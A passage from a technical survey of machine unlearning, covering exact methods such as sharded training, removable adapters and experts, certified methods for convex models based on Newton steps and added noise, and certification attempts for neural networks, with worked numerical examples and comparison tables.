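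This requires knowing the probabilities, which is hopeless for an ordinary deep network. Ullah and colleagues make them computable by adding random noise to each step of gradient descent. The deletion is exact even for losses that are not convex, but their accuracy guarantee covers only smooth convex ones. According to Ullah and Arora, the excess error in the earlier work is of order

1/√n + (√d / (nρ))^(2/3)

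where d is the number of weights and ρ is the cost of a deletion relative to retraining. Cheaper deletions therefore mean a less accurate model, and the loss is greater for models with more weights.

Decision trees need a different approach, because deleting one example can change which question best splits the data, and everything below that question must then be rebuilt. In *Machine Unlearning for Random Forests* (2020), Brophy and Lowd designed a forest, a collection of trees that vote, in which deletion usually takes little computation. As Mercuri and colleagues explain, the method chooses the questions near the top of each tree at random, so they rarely need to change. Further down, it stores the counts used to choose each question. After a deletion, it updates the counts and rebuilds a branch only if a different question would now be better.

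Tavory, Gade and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Unlearning via Quantized Sufficient Statistics*, combine rounding with subtraction. Their classifier has a small fixed part and a large store of sums, one set for each region of the input space. Most deletions are subtractions from these sums, but 0.5% of deletions in their tests triggered a full rebuild. Accuracy was within 2 percentage points of SISA's on 11 of 15 data sets. On tasks with few classes, deletions were 4 to 483 times faster on average, including the rebuilds.

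### Removable parts in large models

Applying SISA directly to a large language model would mean training many models, each on a fraction of the text, and running all of them for every answer. Recent designs instead start from one shared pre-trained model and add removable parts trained on separate data.

*Towards Scalable Exact Machine Unlearning Using Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (Basu Roy Chowdhury, Choromanski and colleagues, 2024) introduces S3T, a method that uses adapters, which are small sets of extra weights added to a layer's frozen weights. S3T trains one layer's adapter on slice 1, freezes it, trains the next layer's adapter on slices 1 and 2, and so on. To forget an example in slice 3, it switches off the adapters from the third onwards, without retraining. Forgetting an example in slice 1 would mean switching off every adapter, so S3T trains several copies with the slices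 in different orders, such as 1-2-3-4, 4-1-2-3, 3-4-1-2 and 2-3-4-1. After a deletion from slice 1, the last copy still has its first three adapters, which were trained only on slices 2, 3 and 4.

With eight orders, S3T handled 1.6 times as many deletions as SISA before it needed full retraining. The restrictions on training reduced accuracy only slightly. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, a 13-billion-weight Llama 2 model scored 51.6% with S3T and 51.8% with ordinary fine-tuning.

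Kuo, Setlur and colleagues (2025), in *Exact Unlearning of Finetuning Data via Model Merging at Scale*, return to unlearning by subtraction. They fine-tune a separate copy of the base model on each person's data, record how much every weight changed, and add all these changes to the base. Each person's change depends only on the base and that person's data, so subtracting it removes that person's influence exactly. To save storage, the company discards the individual changes and recomputes one when that person asks for deletion. Recomputing it requires the person's data again and the same software and hardware as the original fine-tuning.

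Adding together the changes from hundreds of people's fine-tuning harms accuracy because the changes interfere with one another. Kuo and colleagues therefore choose a random direction, up or down, for each weight before training, and allow every person's fine-tuning to move the weight only in that direction. They also record which weights each person's training changed, and use that record when running the model for that person. This raised accuracy by 5 to 80% over plain merging in tests that merged up to 2,500 models, and deletion took up to 250 times less computation than with other merging methods that use such records.

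FlexOlmo, a language model by Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025), has larger removable parts. It is a mixture of experts, a network in which a small router sends each token to a few of several blocks of weights called experts. The developers trained a model of 7 billion weights on public web text. They then trained seven more experts, each on a separate collection such as news, code or Reddit posts, while keeping the public model frozen. The full model averaged 52.4 points across a range of benchmarks, against 42.4 for the public model alone. Removing the news expert made the model worse at writing news and had little effect on other tasks.

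This guarantee applies only to whole collections. To remove one article, the developers would have to give up the entire news expert or retrain it on 50 billion tokens. An optional step, tuning the router, also weakens the guarantee. The developers select public documents that resemble each private collection and use them to adjust the router's weights for all the experts together. Unless they repeat this tuning after removing an expert, the removed collection still slightly influences how the router treats the others. Skipping the step lowers the average only slightly, to 51.3.

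*Train Separately, Merge Together* (2026) extends separate training of experts to post-training, the later stage that teaches a model to follow instructions and reason. It finds that the earlier training methods need substantial changes to work at this stage.

Designs that train a removable part together with the rest of the network, on the same data, are not exact. *Memorization Sinks* (2025) steers the memorisation of repeated documents into particular neurons. Removing those neurons raised the loss on the documents to only about 66% of its level in a model that had not memorised them, so some memorisation remained elsewhere. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) concentrates knowledge of a subject such as biology in chosen weights, but found a small amount of leakage into the others.

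*Unlearning at Scale* (Abdullah X, 2025) records every random choice during training, which avoids the need for separate parts. To delete examples, the program returns to a checkpoint from before the first of them and replays the rest of the training with blanks in their places. On a model with 2.8 billion weights, the result was bit-for-bit identical to that of a separate run without the examples. The method works only if the developers kept the record from the start, and deleting scattered examples takes a lot of computation. If each example occurs once, at a random point in the run, the first of K deleted examples comes on average 1/(K + 1) of the way through, so deleting nine examples means replaying about 90% of the training on average.

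### The shared base model

Most of these designs for large models cannot unlearn pre-training data. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues assume that nobody will ask to delete any of it. Kuo and colleagues state that exact unlearning is impossible when the starting model was trained by some other method or the data to be deleted is no longer available. The base model may also contain the information that someone wants removed. FlexOlmo used a classifier to separate its news collection from public text in the same web crawl, so any news article the classifier missed remains in the base model's training data after the news expert is removed.

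To remove such an article exactly, the developers would have to repeat the base's pre-training, which took three days on 512 Nvidia H100 chips. They would then have to retrain all seven experts, because each had learned to work with the old base. Dividing the pre-training data into shards would confine the retraining to one shard, but each shard's model would learn from much less text. SISA lost so much accuracy on ImageNet because each of its models had too little data.

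## Certified unlearning for convex models

Certified unlearning starts from a finished model, whereas exact unlearning depends on how a company arranged the original training. Certified unlearning moves the model's weights close to those of a model retrained without the deleted data, and random noise hides the remaining difference.

Most of the proofs cover only convex losses, such as those of linear and logistic regression, and many require the loss to be strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards by at least a fixed amount μ in every direction. A strongly convex loss has exactly one minimum, and any point where the gradient has length g is at most g/μ away from it. The loss in logistic regression can be nearly flat in some directions, so developers usually add a penalty such as (λ/2)‖w‖² on the weights w, which makes it strongly convex.

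### What the certificate compares

Let A be the training algorithm, D the full data set, U the forget set and M the removal procedure. Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, compare these two random models:

M(A(D), D, U) and A(D without U)

Removal is certified if its output is (ε, δ)-indistinguishable from that of retraining without the forget set, for every data set and every forget set up to the permitted size. The training algorithm must therefore be random, because a deterministic one would always return the same retrained model, and an observer could detect any removal procedure whose output differed from it even slightly. As a result, every model contains noise, even if nobody ever asks for a deletion.

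Sekhari, Acharya and colleagues (2021), in *Remember What You Want to Forget*, use a different reference:

M(U, A(D), T(D)) and M(∅, A(D without U), T(D without U))

Here T(D) is a set of statistics that the company stores about its data, and ∅ is an empty request. The reference is now a model trained without the forget set and then put through the unlearning procedure with an empty request. Training can be deterministic because the procedure adds the noise in both cases.

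The second definition is more general, but it means little without a separate accuracy requirement. A procedure that set all weights to zero regardless of the request would satisfy it with ε = δ = 0.

Researchers still disagree about how strict the comparison should be. Lu, Sekhari and Sridharan (2025), in *System-Aware Unlearning Algorithms*, consider both versions too demanding because both protect against an attacker who may know the whole retain set. They propose protecting only against an attacker who can obtain what the system has stored, so a system that stores less can unlearn more efficiently.

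### One Newton step

Guo and colleagues' method is easiest to follow for a model that estimates a single number. Suppose the training data are 2, 4 and 9, and the loss is the sum of (w − x)²/2 over the examples. The best estimate is the mean, 5. Now someone asks the company to remove the 9. For the two remaining examples, the gradient at 5 is (5 − 2) + (5 − 4) = 4. Each example contributes a curvature of 1, so the total curvature is 2. Newton's method divides the gradient by the curvature and moves that far downhill:

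5 − 4/2 = 3

This is the mean of 2 and 4, so a single step lands exactly on the retrained model.

With many weights, the curvature becomes a matrix H of second derivatives, computed on the retain set at the old weights w*:

w⁻ = w* − H⁻¹ · (gradient of the retain set's loss at w*)

The company can compute that gradient from the forgotten example alone. All the gradients add up to zero at the old minimum, so the retain set's gradient is the forgotten example's gradient with its sign reversed. In the example, the 9 contributes 5 − 9 = −4, so the retain set's gradient is 4. The company can also compute most of the curvature matrix in advance. Inverting the matrix takes on the order of d³ operations for d weights, which is quick for a thousand weights, but with a million weights the matrix would have a trillion entries.

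A Newton step uses a quadratic approximation of the loss. For linear regression with squared loss, the approximation is exact, so Guo and colleagues' method achieves ε = 0 without adding noise.

For logistic regression it is only approximately right, because the curvature changes with the weights. Take the ten emails of the naive Bayes example, four of them spam, and a logistic model with a single weight w that gives every email the same spam probability, p = 1/(1 + e^(−w)). Without a penalty, training arrives at p = 0.4, which means w = −0.405. If the company removes one spam email, retraining would give p = 1/3 and w = −0.693. The Newton step gives

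gradient = 9 · 0.4 − 3 = 0.6

curvature = 9 · 0.4 · 0.6 = 2.16

new weight = −0.405 − 0.6/2.16 = −0.683

The model's spam probability is now 33.55%, instead of the 33.33% that retraining would give. The step fell short because the curvature per email decreases from 0.24 to 0.22 as the weight changes. The gradient is still about 0.02, but it would be zero for a retrained model. Anyone who had the nine remaining emails could compute this gradient and conclude that the model came from unlearning.

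Guo and colleagues give a starker example of why it is not enough for a model's weights to be close to those of a retrained model. Suppose each training example has a feature that no other example has. A regularized linear model gives that feature a non-zero weight only if it was trained on the example. A removal procedure that shrank the weight to 0.0001 would still reveal that the example had been in the training data.

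### Hiding the error

Guo and colleagues first bound the leftover gradient. Let C be the greatest length of the gradient for any one example, and let γ limit how fast the loss's second derivative can change. If no input is longer than 1, then after one removal from n examples

leftover gradient ≤ 4γC² / (λ²(n − 1))

For logistic regression C = 1 and γ = 1/4, so the bound is 1/(λ²(n − 1)). The proof uses convexity to limit the length of the Newton step. A convex loss plus the penalty has curvature of at least λ(n − 1) in every direction, so the step's length is at most 2C/(λ(n − 1)), and the curvature can't change much over that distance. If the loss could curve downwards, H might have no inverse and the step could be arbitrarily long.

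Random noise then hides the gradient u that remains after unlearning. Before the original training, the program draws a random vector b and adds the term b · w to the loss. The unlearned weights are the exact minimum of the same loss with b − u in place of b, so retraining with a slightly different random draw would have produced the same model. If the distribution of b is wide compared with u, the two draws are almost equally likely, and nobody can tell from the model which of them occurred. This argument uses convexity again: each b leads to exactly one minimum, so a bound on the probabilities of the draws also bounds the probabilities of the models.

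If the noise is Gaussian and the leftover gradient is never longer than r, its standard deviation has to be

σ = (r/ε) · √(2 ln(1.5/δ))

In the email example r = 0.02, so with ε = 1 and δ = 0.0001, σ is about 0.09. Noise of this size typically shifts the trained weight by about 0.04, while removing the email shifts it by 0.28.

The leftover gradients of successive removals add up. Once the bound on their sum exceeds r, the limit the noise was designed for, the company has to retrain with fresh noise. The formula above is too pessimistic for tracking this sum, so Guo and colleagues also derive a bound that the company computes from its own data. In their tests, this bound was several orders of magnitude lower than the formula's, but the true gradient was much lower still, so the company would retrain more often than it needs to.

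The method was tested on a million photographs of scenes from the LSUN dataset. The features came from a network already trained on public images, and only the linear classifier on top was trained on LSUN. At ε = 1, the classifier could handle more than 10,000 removals before it needed retraining, but its accuracy was 83.3% instead of 88.6%. A removal took 0.48 seconds, and retraining took 124 seconds. In a separate test on handwritten 3s and 8s, removing oddly shaped digits required the largest updates, which fits the finding that networks mostly memorise unusual examples.

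The certificate for LSUN doesn't cover the images used to train the feature network. Guo and colleagues suggest that if those images are also private, the feature network can be trained with differential privacy and its ε added to that of the linear layer. With ε at about 0.1 and ten removals, this method reached 71.2% accuracy on photographs of house numbers, compared with 22.7% for a network trained privately from end to end.

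Nearly every method of this kind also leaves settings such as λ unchanged after a deletion, even though the deleted example may have influenced them. Developers usually choose these settings by cross-validation, trying several values and keeping the one that best predicts held-out parts of the data. Suriyakumar and Wilson (2022), in *Algorithms that Approximate Data Removal*, prove that the approximate methods proposed up to then can fail to unlearn when settings are chosen this way. They also reduce the computation needed when requests arrive one at a time, by reusing one inverted curvature matrix instead of inverting a new one for each request.

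### Deleting by gradient descent

Descent-to-Delete, a method by Neel and colleagues, starts from the old weights, takes a fixed number of gradient steps on the retain set, and adds Gaussian noise to the weights before they are published. It does not need the Hessian matrix.

Strong convexity is needed twice in the proof. It ensures that adding or removing one of n examples moves the minimum by at most 2L/(μn), where L is the greatest length of any example's gradient. It also makes gradient descent converge at a steady rate. If β is the greatest curvature of the loss, each step multiplies the distance to the minimum by at most

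q = (β − μ)/(β + μ)

For a loss whose curvature is always between 1 and 3, q is 1/2, so five steps bring the weights 32 times closer.

With this method, errors don't accumulate across requests. Let s be the farthest that one request can move the minimum. If the weights are a distance a from the old minimum, they are at most a + s from the new one, and after k steps at most q^k · (a + s). The distance therefore stays below s · q^k/(1 − q^k) after any number of requests, which is s/31 in the example. The same amount of noise is enough for every request, and the guarantee holds even if people choose their requests after seeing the published models.

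If the loss is convex but not strongly convex, it may be almost flat around its minimum, so removing one example could move the minimum a long way. In this case, Neel and colleagues add a penalty to the loss. A larger penalty makes the minimum more stable, so less noise is needed, but it also moves the minimum away from that of the original loss. Even with the best choice of penalty size, their bound on the excess training loss falls only as n^(−2/5), compared with n^(−2) for strongly convex losses.

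The saving in computation is modest. Every step passes over the whole retain set, and retraining to the same accuracy takes only about ln(εn/√d) more steps than unlearning, ignoring constants. For n = 1,000,000 examples, d = 100 weights and ε = 1, that is about 12 more steps.

Doikov and Koloskova (2026), in *On Optimization Complexity of Second-Order Certified Unlearning*, show when repeated Newton steps are better than gradient descent. For logistic regression with a squared penalty, the number of steps in both methods grows only logarithmically with the required precision. In gradient descent, this logarithm is multiplied by a factor that is greater for larger inputs and weaker penalties. In their version of Newton's method, the logarithm is instead added to another term, which is small if the forget set is a small share of the data or if the trained model already predicts the forget set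 well. They bound the distance between the old and new solutions using the convexity of the loss and the strong convexity of the penalty. They also add less noise in directions where the retain set determines the weights closely.

Descent-to-Delete has the company publish noisy weights, keep the noiseless ones secret and start from them at the next request. The guarantee doesn't hold against someone who steals the noiseless weights. For strongly convex losses, the company can start from the published weights instead, though this takes a few more steps. Neel and colleagues found no useful way to do this for losses that are convex but not strongly convex.

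Certified unlearning, as usually defined, also covers only the model published after a deletion. Someone who kept the earlier model can compare the two, and the difference may reveal the deleted example. Descent-to-Delete limits this leak by adding fresh noise at every publication, which makes the pair of models (2ε, 2δ)-differentially private. Guo and colleagues add noise only during training, so their method lacks this protection.

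### How many deletions a model can bear

Even perfect unlearning can make a model less accurate. Sekhari and colleagues give the example of averaging coin flips, with heads as 1 and tails as 0. Suppose a fair coin gives 500 heads in 1,000 flips, and then the people who contributed 200 of the heads ask for deletion. The retrained estimate is 300/800 = 0.375, which fits the remaining data exactly but is a bad estimate for the next flip.

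They therefore define deletion capacity as the largest number of points that can be deleted, even if the most harmful ones are chosen, while the expected loss on new data stays within 0.01 of the best possible. With squared loss, this allows the estimate in the coin example to be off by at most 0.1, so the capacity is 166 deletions. They prove that for some losses, no certified method can have a capacity above a certain fraction of n, even if it keeps all the data.

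Their own method also takes a Newton step, but adds the noise after it. The company stores summary statistics such as the curvature matrix, whose size does not depend on n, and can discard the training examples. It needs some such record because the model and the deleted data alone may not determine what the model should become. For example, the mean of 2, 4 and 9 is 5, and so is the mean of 1 and 9, but removing the 9 should give 3 in the first case and 1 in the second. Radić, Singhal and Sanyal (2026), in *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization*, use this kind of ambiguity to derive lower bounds on the error of any procedure that receives only the model and the forget set.

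Sekhari and colleagues compare their method with differential privacy, which provides unlearning automatically. If training hides the presence of any m of the n training examples, the model can stay as it is when they are deleted. But m deletions can shift the minimum by a distance of order m/n, and the noise has to hide the whole shift. Independent noise in each of d weights has a total length about √d times that of the noise in one weight, so the model stays accurate only while √d · m/n is small. This limits m to about n/√d. Their method first takes a Newton step, so the noise has to cover only the remaining error, which is of order (m/n)². The model then stays accurate while √d · (m/n)² is small, which raises the limit on m to about n/d^(1/4).

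The table gives both limits for a million training examples. It leaves out constants and the dependence on ε and δ, so it shows only how capacity shrinks as models grow.

| Weights | Differential privacy | Newton step with noise |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100,000 | 316,000 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 31,600 |

*Tight Bounds for Machine Unlearning via Differential Privacy* (Huang and Canonne, 2023) closed the gap between Sekhari and colleagues' upper and lower bounds on the deletion capacity that differential privacy can provide.

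The proof for the Newton method assumes strong convexity, which again keeps the minimum stable and the curvature matrix invertible. Sekhari and colleagues extend the proof to other convex losses by adding a small penalty.

### How accurate certified unlearning can be

In *The Utility and Complexity of in- and out-of-Distribution Machine Unlearning*, Allouah, Kazdan and colleagues (2024) claimed that capacity need not decline with the number of weights and can be of order n√α, where α is the permitted excess loss. Like Descent-to-Delete, their method starts from the old weights, minimises the loss on the retain set and adds noise.

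Regehr, Kamath and Lowy (2026), in *Near-Optimal Machine Unlearning Utility for Smooth Strongly Convex Losses*, found a gap in the proof. The proof estimates the loss on new data near the minimum of the retain set's loss and treats the slope of the new-data loss there as zero, which is generally true only of the retain set's loss. In the coin example, the retain set's minimum is at 0.375, where the loss on new flips has a slope of 2 · (0.375 − 0.5) = −0.25.

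Their corrected proof works with distances between weights instead. Strong convexity implies that a nearly minimal loss on the retain set puts the weights near the retrained ones, and that those are near the weights trained on all the data. The excess loss is then of order

1/n + (m/n)²

Setting (m/n)² equal to α gives m = n√α, so the claimed capacity still holds, up to a factor that depends on how unevenly the loss curves. Allouah and colleagues have since also corrected their analysis.

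Retraining from scratch has the same excess loss, so its capacity doesn't shrink with the number of weights either. The factor of d^(1/4) in Sekhari and colleagues' result therefore comes from their shortcut. Regehr and colleagues also tighten the accuracy bound for that shortcut, but the noise still makes its capacity fall by a factor of d^(1/4).

They then ask whether any certified method could be more accurate than retraining. Up to constants and the same factor for uneven curvature, the lowest excess loss that any method can guarantee is

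1/n + (m/n)² · e^(−2ε/(d + 2))

The 1/n term is the error from learning on a limited sample, and the rest is the error from deletion. For a model with 100 weights and ε = 1, the exponential factor is 0.98, so unlearning can gain almost no accuracy over retraining. Halving the error from deletion would take an ε of about 35, at which the certificate is practically worthless. At large ε, the method that achieves the bound usually returns a model close to the one trained on all the data, including the forget set. To satisfy the definition, it occasionally returns a model from a wide region around the retrained solution when there is nothing to delete. At any ε that offers real protection, certified unlearning can save computation or storage but can't be much more accurate than retraining.

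Regehr and colleagues also object to how earlier work measured accuracy. Sekhari and colleagues measured it only for models produced after a deletion. Under that measure, the best method returns a deliberately noisy model when it detects a reduced data set with no deletion request. This noisy model is the reference that the unlearned model must match, and the noise makes it easier to match. Regehr and colleagues consider this contrary to the spirit of unlearning and require the reference model to be accurate too.

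### As many weights as examples

These results assume that the loss on every example is strongly convex, with a μ that stays fixed as the data set grows. *Gaussian Certified Unlearning in High Dimensions* (Pandey, Auddy and colleagues, 2025) shows that this assumption fails when the number of weights grows in proportion to the number of examples, even for linear regression with a squared penalty, where the total loss is still strongly convex. One example's squared error curves only in the direction of that example's input. In all other directions, the only curvature comes from the example's share of the penalty, which is of order λ/n and vanishes as n grows.

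Pandey and colleagues use weaker assumptions and a different certificate. Their certificate requires that telling an unlearned model from the reference be at least as hard as telling apart two bell curves whose centres are ε standard deviations apart. This has to hold only for most data sets that could have arisen. They prove that one Newton step with Gaussian noise satisfies this certificate, and that the loss of accuracy vanishes as n grows. Earlier work by Zou and colleagues needed at least two steps, even to remove a single example, because it used a certificate based on ε alone, which requires far more noise when there are many weights.

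This result requires the number of deletions to grow more slowly than n^(1/4), which is about 32 for a million examples. Logarithmic factors reduce the limit further. Sekhari and colleagues' formula would give a limit of about 31,600 deletions for a model with a million weights trained on a million examples, but its assumptions don't hold for such a model.

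## Certified unlearning for neural networks

Certificates for convex models rely on a proof that the original solution is close to the retrained one. Nobody has a comparable bound for neural networks, whose losses are non-convex. In July 2026, Doikov and Koloskova's example of a model that met all their assumptions was still linear. Certified methods for neural networks either replace convexity with other assumptions, which real networks rarely satisfy, or add enough noise to hide almost the whole original model.

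### What breaks without convexity

Suppose a model has a single weight w, and each training example contributes a loss of either (w² − 1)² − 0.1w or (w² − 1)² + 0.1w. The average loss has two minima, near w = 1 and w = −1. If 501 examples have the minus sign and 500 have the plus sign, the minimum near 1 is slightly lower. Removing two of the 501 makes the minimum near −1 lower, so the best weight moves by about 2. It would move just as far if the counts were 500,001 and 500,000. With a strongly convex loss, the distance would shrink in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of training examples.

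Gradient descent follows the slope down from its starting point, so it may not reach the lowest minimum. If a loss has minima near −1 and 1 and a peak at 0 between them, a run that starts at 0.01 ends near 1 and a run that starts at −0.01 ends near −1. A small difference that one example causes early in training can grow in the same way. Let β be the greatest absolute curvature of the loss in any direction. One step with learning rate η can then multiply the distance between two runs by up to 1 + ηβ. With a convex loss and a small enough learning rate, a step never increases that distance.

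Newton's method fails in a different way, when the curvature is negative or close to zero. The curvature in this example is 12w² − 4, which is negative between about −0.58 and 0.58. At w = 0.1 the gradient is about −0.4 and the curvature about −3.9. Subtracting their ratio from the weight moves it to almost exactly 0, where the loss has a local maximum. At w = 0.58 the curvature is only about 0.04, and the step moves the weight to about 42.

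Pandey and colleagues expect their proofs to extend to some non-convex losses, if the minimum stays in the same valley after the data are removed and the loss is strongly convex throughout that valley. But a network retrained from a new random start may end in a different valley, and a certificate that compares the unlearned network with one retrained this way has to allow for that.

### Noise at every training step

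Chien, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Langevin Unlearning*, deal with the many valleys by making training so random that its starting point stops mattering. Each step adds Gaussian noise z to the weights and pulls them back if they leave a ball of radius R:

w′ = project(w − η · gradient + √(2ησ²) · z)

If this continues for long enough, the probability distribution of the weights settles into one that depends on the data but not on the starting point. In the example with two valleys and σ² = 0.1, the removal moves the best weight from one valley to the other but hardly changes this distribution. The weight would spend about 50.05% of its time on the side of w = 1 before the removal and about 49.95% after it.

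To unlearn, the company continues the same noisy training on the retain set, which moves the distribution towards the one that retraining would produce. Chien and colleagues prove that the gap between the two is initially of order 1/n², in a measure related to ε, and shrinks exponentially with the number of steps. Retraining starts from a much larger gap, so it needs more steps.

However, the noise has to carry the weights over the hills between valleys, and this takes exponentially longer as the hills get higher relative to the noise. The proof has to allow for the worst case, so its step count contains a factor of at least

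e^(4R²/s²)

where s is the standard deviation of the noise that one step adds to each weight. If R is only ten times s, this factor is about 10^174. Chien and colleagues write that the non-convex bound is "not tight enough to be applied in practice", and they tested the method only on logistic regression.

### A Newton step with added curvature

Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Certified Unlearning for Deep Neural Networks*, keep the Newton step of the convex methods but add a constant λ to the curvature in every direction:

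w⁻ = w* − (H + λI)⁻¹ · (gradient of the retain set's loss at w*)

In the one-weight example at w = 0.1, λ = 10 changes the curvature from −3.9 to 6.1, and the weight moves downhill to 0.16. Zhang and colleagues also limit the length of the weight vector to C during training. If M is the fastest rate at which the curvature can change and λ_min is the smallest curvature at w*, they prove that

distance to the retrained solution ≤ 2C(MC + λ) / (λ + λ_min)

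The noise has to hide this distance. Two weight vectors of length at most C are at most 2C apart, but when λ_min is zero or negative, the bound is greater than 2C for every choice of λ. The company could therefore use less noise if it skipped the Newton step.

The measurements also suggest that the Newton step achieved little. On a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, raising λ from 0 to 10,000 lowered the computed bound on the distance to the retrained model from 35,078 to 43.8, while the true distance fell only from 26.5 to 26.2. A λ of 10,000 makes the Newton step tiny, so the original model was probably about as close to the retrained model as the unlearned one was. Accuracy on the forget set was 88.0% before unlearning and 87.8% after it, compared with 82.7% for the retrained model.

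Zhang and colleagues treat M and the smoothness constant as adjustable settings, because computing them for a real network is intractable, and they concede that this makes the stated level of certification imprecise. They tested how the noise affects accuracy using budgets such as ε = 1,000 with δ = 0.1, which make the guarantee meaningless in practice. The method was more than ten times faster than retraining. They have since corrected the bound for their fastest version, which estimates the curvature from a sample of the data. The corrected bound has a term that doesn't vanish as λ grows.

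### Rewinding the training

*Rewind-to-Delete* (Mu and Klabjan, 2024) describes a method that returns to an earlier checkpoint. The developer trains the model for T steps of gradient descent and saves the weights K steps before the end. When a deletion request arrives, the developer loads this checkpoint, takes K steps on the retain set and adds noise. The forget set has already influenced the checkpoint, unlike in SISA training, where the checkpoint dates from before the model saw the forgotten example. The noise therefore has to hide the remaining difference from a model trained only on the retain set.

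If the company never saved a checkpoint, it can compute one by running gradient descent backwards. Each backward step solves for the earlier weights that would have led to the current ones, which is possible when the learning rate is below 1/β.

For m removed examples out of n, and gradients no longer than G, the noise needs a standard deviation of

σ = 2mG · h(K) · √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / (βnε)

h(K) = [(1 + ηβn/(n − m))^(T−K) − 1] · (1 + ηβ)^K

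The bracketed term bounds how far training with and without the forget set can have drifted apart by the checkpoint, and the last factor bounds how much that gap can grow over the remaining K steps. Both bounds grow exponentially with the number of steps. If ηβ = 0.01, T = 1,000 and the company removes 1% of the data, repeating the last 500 steps lowers the required noise by less than 6% compared with repeating none. Repeating 900 lowers it by 42%, and repeating 990 by 91%. If G equals β, the noise after 900 repeated steps is still about 1,300 per weight at ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001.

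Kwok and colleagues found that training runs quickly become less sensitive to small changes, so real runs probably diverge much less than in this worst case. But the proof can't use this finding without a bound on how fast the sensitivity falls.

Mu and Klabjan tested the method on hospital records and on a ResNet-18, a standard image network, trained to classify the faces of 100 celebrities as male or female. They trained on large batches, although the theorem covers only steps that use all the data. They removed all the data of randomly chosen people, 1 to 2% of the total, and estimated β and G by sampling. In their main comparison, they added the same noise of 0.01 per weight for every certified method, regardless of how much its proof required. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the face network scored 0.953 on test images after repeating 74% of its training, while a fully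 retrained one scored 0.984.

### The assumptions behind these proofs

Another approach is to change the training so that each stage has only one solution. Hu, Duan and Zhang (2026), in *The Forgetting-Retention Dilemma*, study models that learn a series of tasks. Training on each task minimises its loss plus a penalty of (λ/2) times the squared distance from the previous weights. If the loss's smallest curvature is μ and λ + μ > 0, this sum is strongly convex and has a single minimum. But if μ is negative, each new task can still multiply the distance between two runs by up to λ/(λ + μ). With μ = −1 and λ = 11, this factor is 1.1, so the distance could become 6.7 times as large over 20 tasks.

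The table lists the main assumptions of these methods. It includes the method of Allouah and colleagues from the previous section, which they also proposed for some non-convex losses.

| Method | Assumptions | Main weakness for neural networks |
|---|---|---|
| Langevin unlearning (Chien and colleagues) | Smooth loss with a known constant; noise at every training step | Step count exponential in the squared radius |
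| Newton step with added curvature (Zhang and colleagues) | Smooth loss; known smallest curvature; limited weights | Error bound above 2C if any curvature is negative |
| Rewind-to-delete (Mu and Klabjan) | Smooth loss with a known constant; training by full gradient descent | Noise exponential in the number of steps |
| Allouah and colleagues | Smooth loss; a unique minimiser | Networks have many equivalent minimisers |
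| Task-by-task training (Hu and colleagues) | Bounded curvature; weights that stay near their starting point | Differences can grow from task to task |

A loss is smooth if, for some finite β, its gradient changes by at most β times the distance the weights move. Many networks use the ReLU function, which returns zero for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged. Its slope jumps from 0 to 1 at zero, so the network's gradient can jump too, in which case no finite β exists. Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks*, point out that requiring a unique minimiser rules out virtually all practical networks. Reordering a layer's neurons is enough to give a second minimiser.

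### Hiding the whole model

Noise alone can certify any network, without assumptions about the loss. Shorten the weight vector to length C if it is longer, and do the same for the retrained model. The two are then at most 2C apart, and Gaussian noise can hide that distance if its standard deviation is

σ = (2C/ε) · √(2 ln(1.25/δ))

At ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, the noise added to each weight has a standard deviation of about 9.7C, where C is the maximum length of the weight vector. For a network with ten million weights, the noise would have a total length of about 31,000C. The company would then have to retrain the network on the retain set, starting from weights that are practically random noise.

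Koloskova and colleagues spread this noise over many steps of fine-tuning on the retain set. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of 187 works, describe such noisy fine-tuning as a way to certify non-convex models. Write clip(v, C) for the vector v shortened to length C if it is longer. The procedure is

w_0 = clip(original weights, C0)

w_(t+1) = w_t − η · [clip(gradient, C1) + λw_t] + noise

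The gradient is computed on the retain set only, and the λ term shrinks the weights slightly at each step. As in Sekhari and colleagues' definition, the unlearned model is compared with a retrained model that has gone through the same procedure.

The proof compares two runs, one starting from the original model and the other from the retrained one. They are at most 2C0 apart at first. With λ = 0, each step can add at most 2ηC1 to this distance, because neither clipped gradient is longer than C1. This bound holds for any loss, so the proof doesn't require the loss to be convex or smooth. After T steps, the noise has to mask a total distance of 2C0 + 2ηC1T.

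Hiding a distance a uses up an amount of privacy proportional to a²/σ². If ten steps each hide a tenth of the distance, each uses a hundredth as much, so together they use only a tenth. Noise of a given size can therefore hide more when it comes in many portions. Koloskova and colleagues' Theorem 4.1 gives the variance needed at each step when λ = 0:

σ² = 9 ln(1/δ) · (C0 + C1ηT)² / (ε²T)

With a learning rate of η = C0/(C1T), this becomes

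σ² = 36 ln(1/δ) · C0² / (ε²T)

The variance per step falls as 1/T. But the variances of independent noise add up, and over T steps the total is always

36 ln(1/δ) · C0² / ε²

At ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, the noise has a standard deviation of about 20C0 per weight, roughly twice as large as when all the noise is added at once. It is larger mainly because the clipped gradients can double the distance that the noise has to mask.

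Any gain in accuracy must therefore come from the learning steps in between. At this learning rate, all T of them together move the weights by at most C0, whereas the accumulated noise in a network of 20,000 weights has a length of about 2,900C0. Most of the recovery has to come from ordinary fine-tuning afterwards, which doesn't weaken the certificate because it uses only the retain set.

A second version of the method clips the weights instead of the gradients at every step. Each step limits the weight vector to a length of at most C2 and adds fresh noise, which multiplies δ by a factor below 1. At ε = 1, noise of 3C2 per weight gives a factor of about 0.03, so four steps bring δ below 0.00001. Earlier noise doesn't accumulate, because the next step clips it along with the weights. But clipping also limits the remaining signal to length C2, and in a large network the noise is far longer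 than that.

### Results against retraining

Koloskova and colleagues tested both versions with ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, removing a random 10% of the training data. The network for MNIST had about 4,000 weights and the one for CIFAR-10 about 20,000. Unlearning took fewer than 100 noisy steps, followed by ordinary fine-tuning. The table shows how many passes through the data each method needed to reach a given accuracy on CIFAR-10.

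| Accuracy | Retraining | Noise added once | Clipped gradients | Clipped weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| 35% | 11 | 7 | 6 | 6 |
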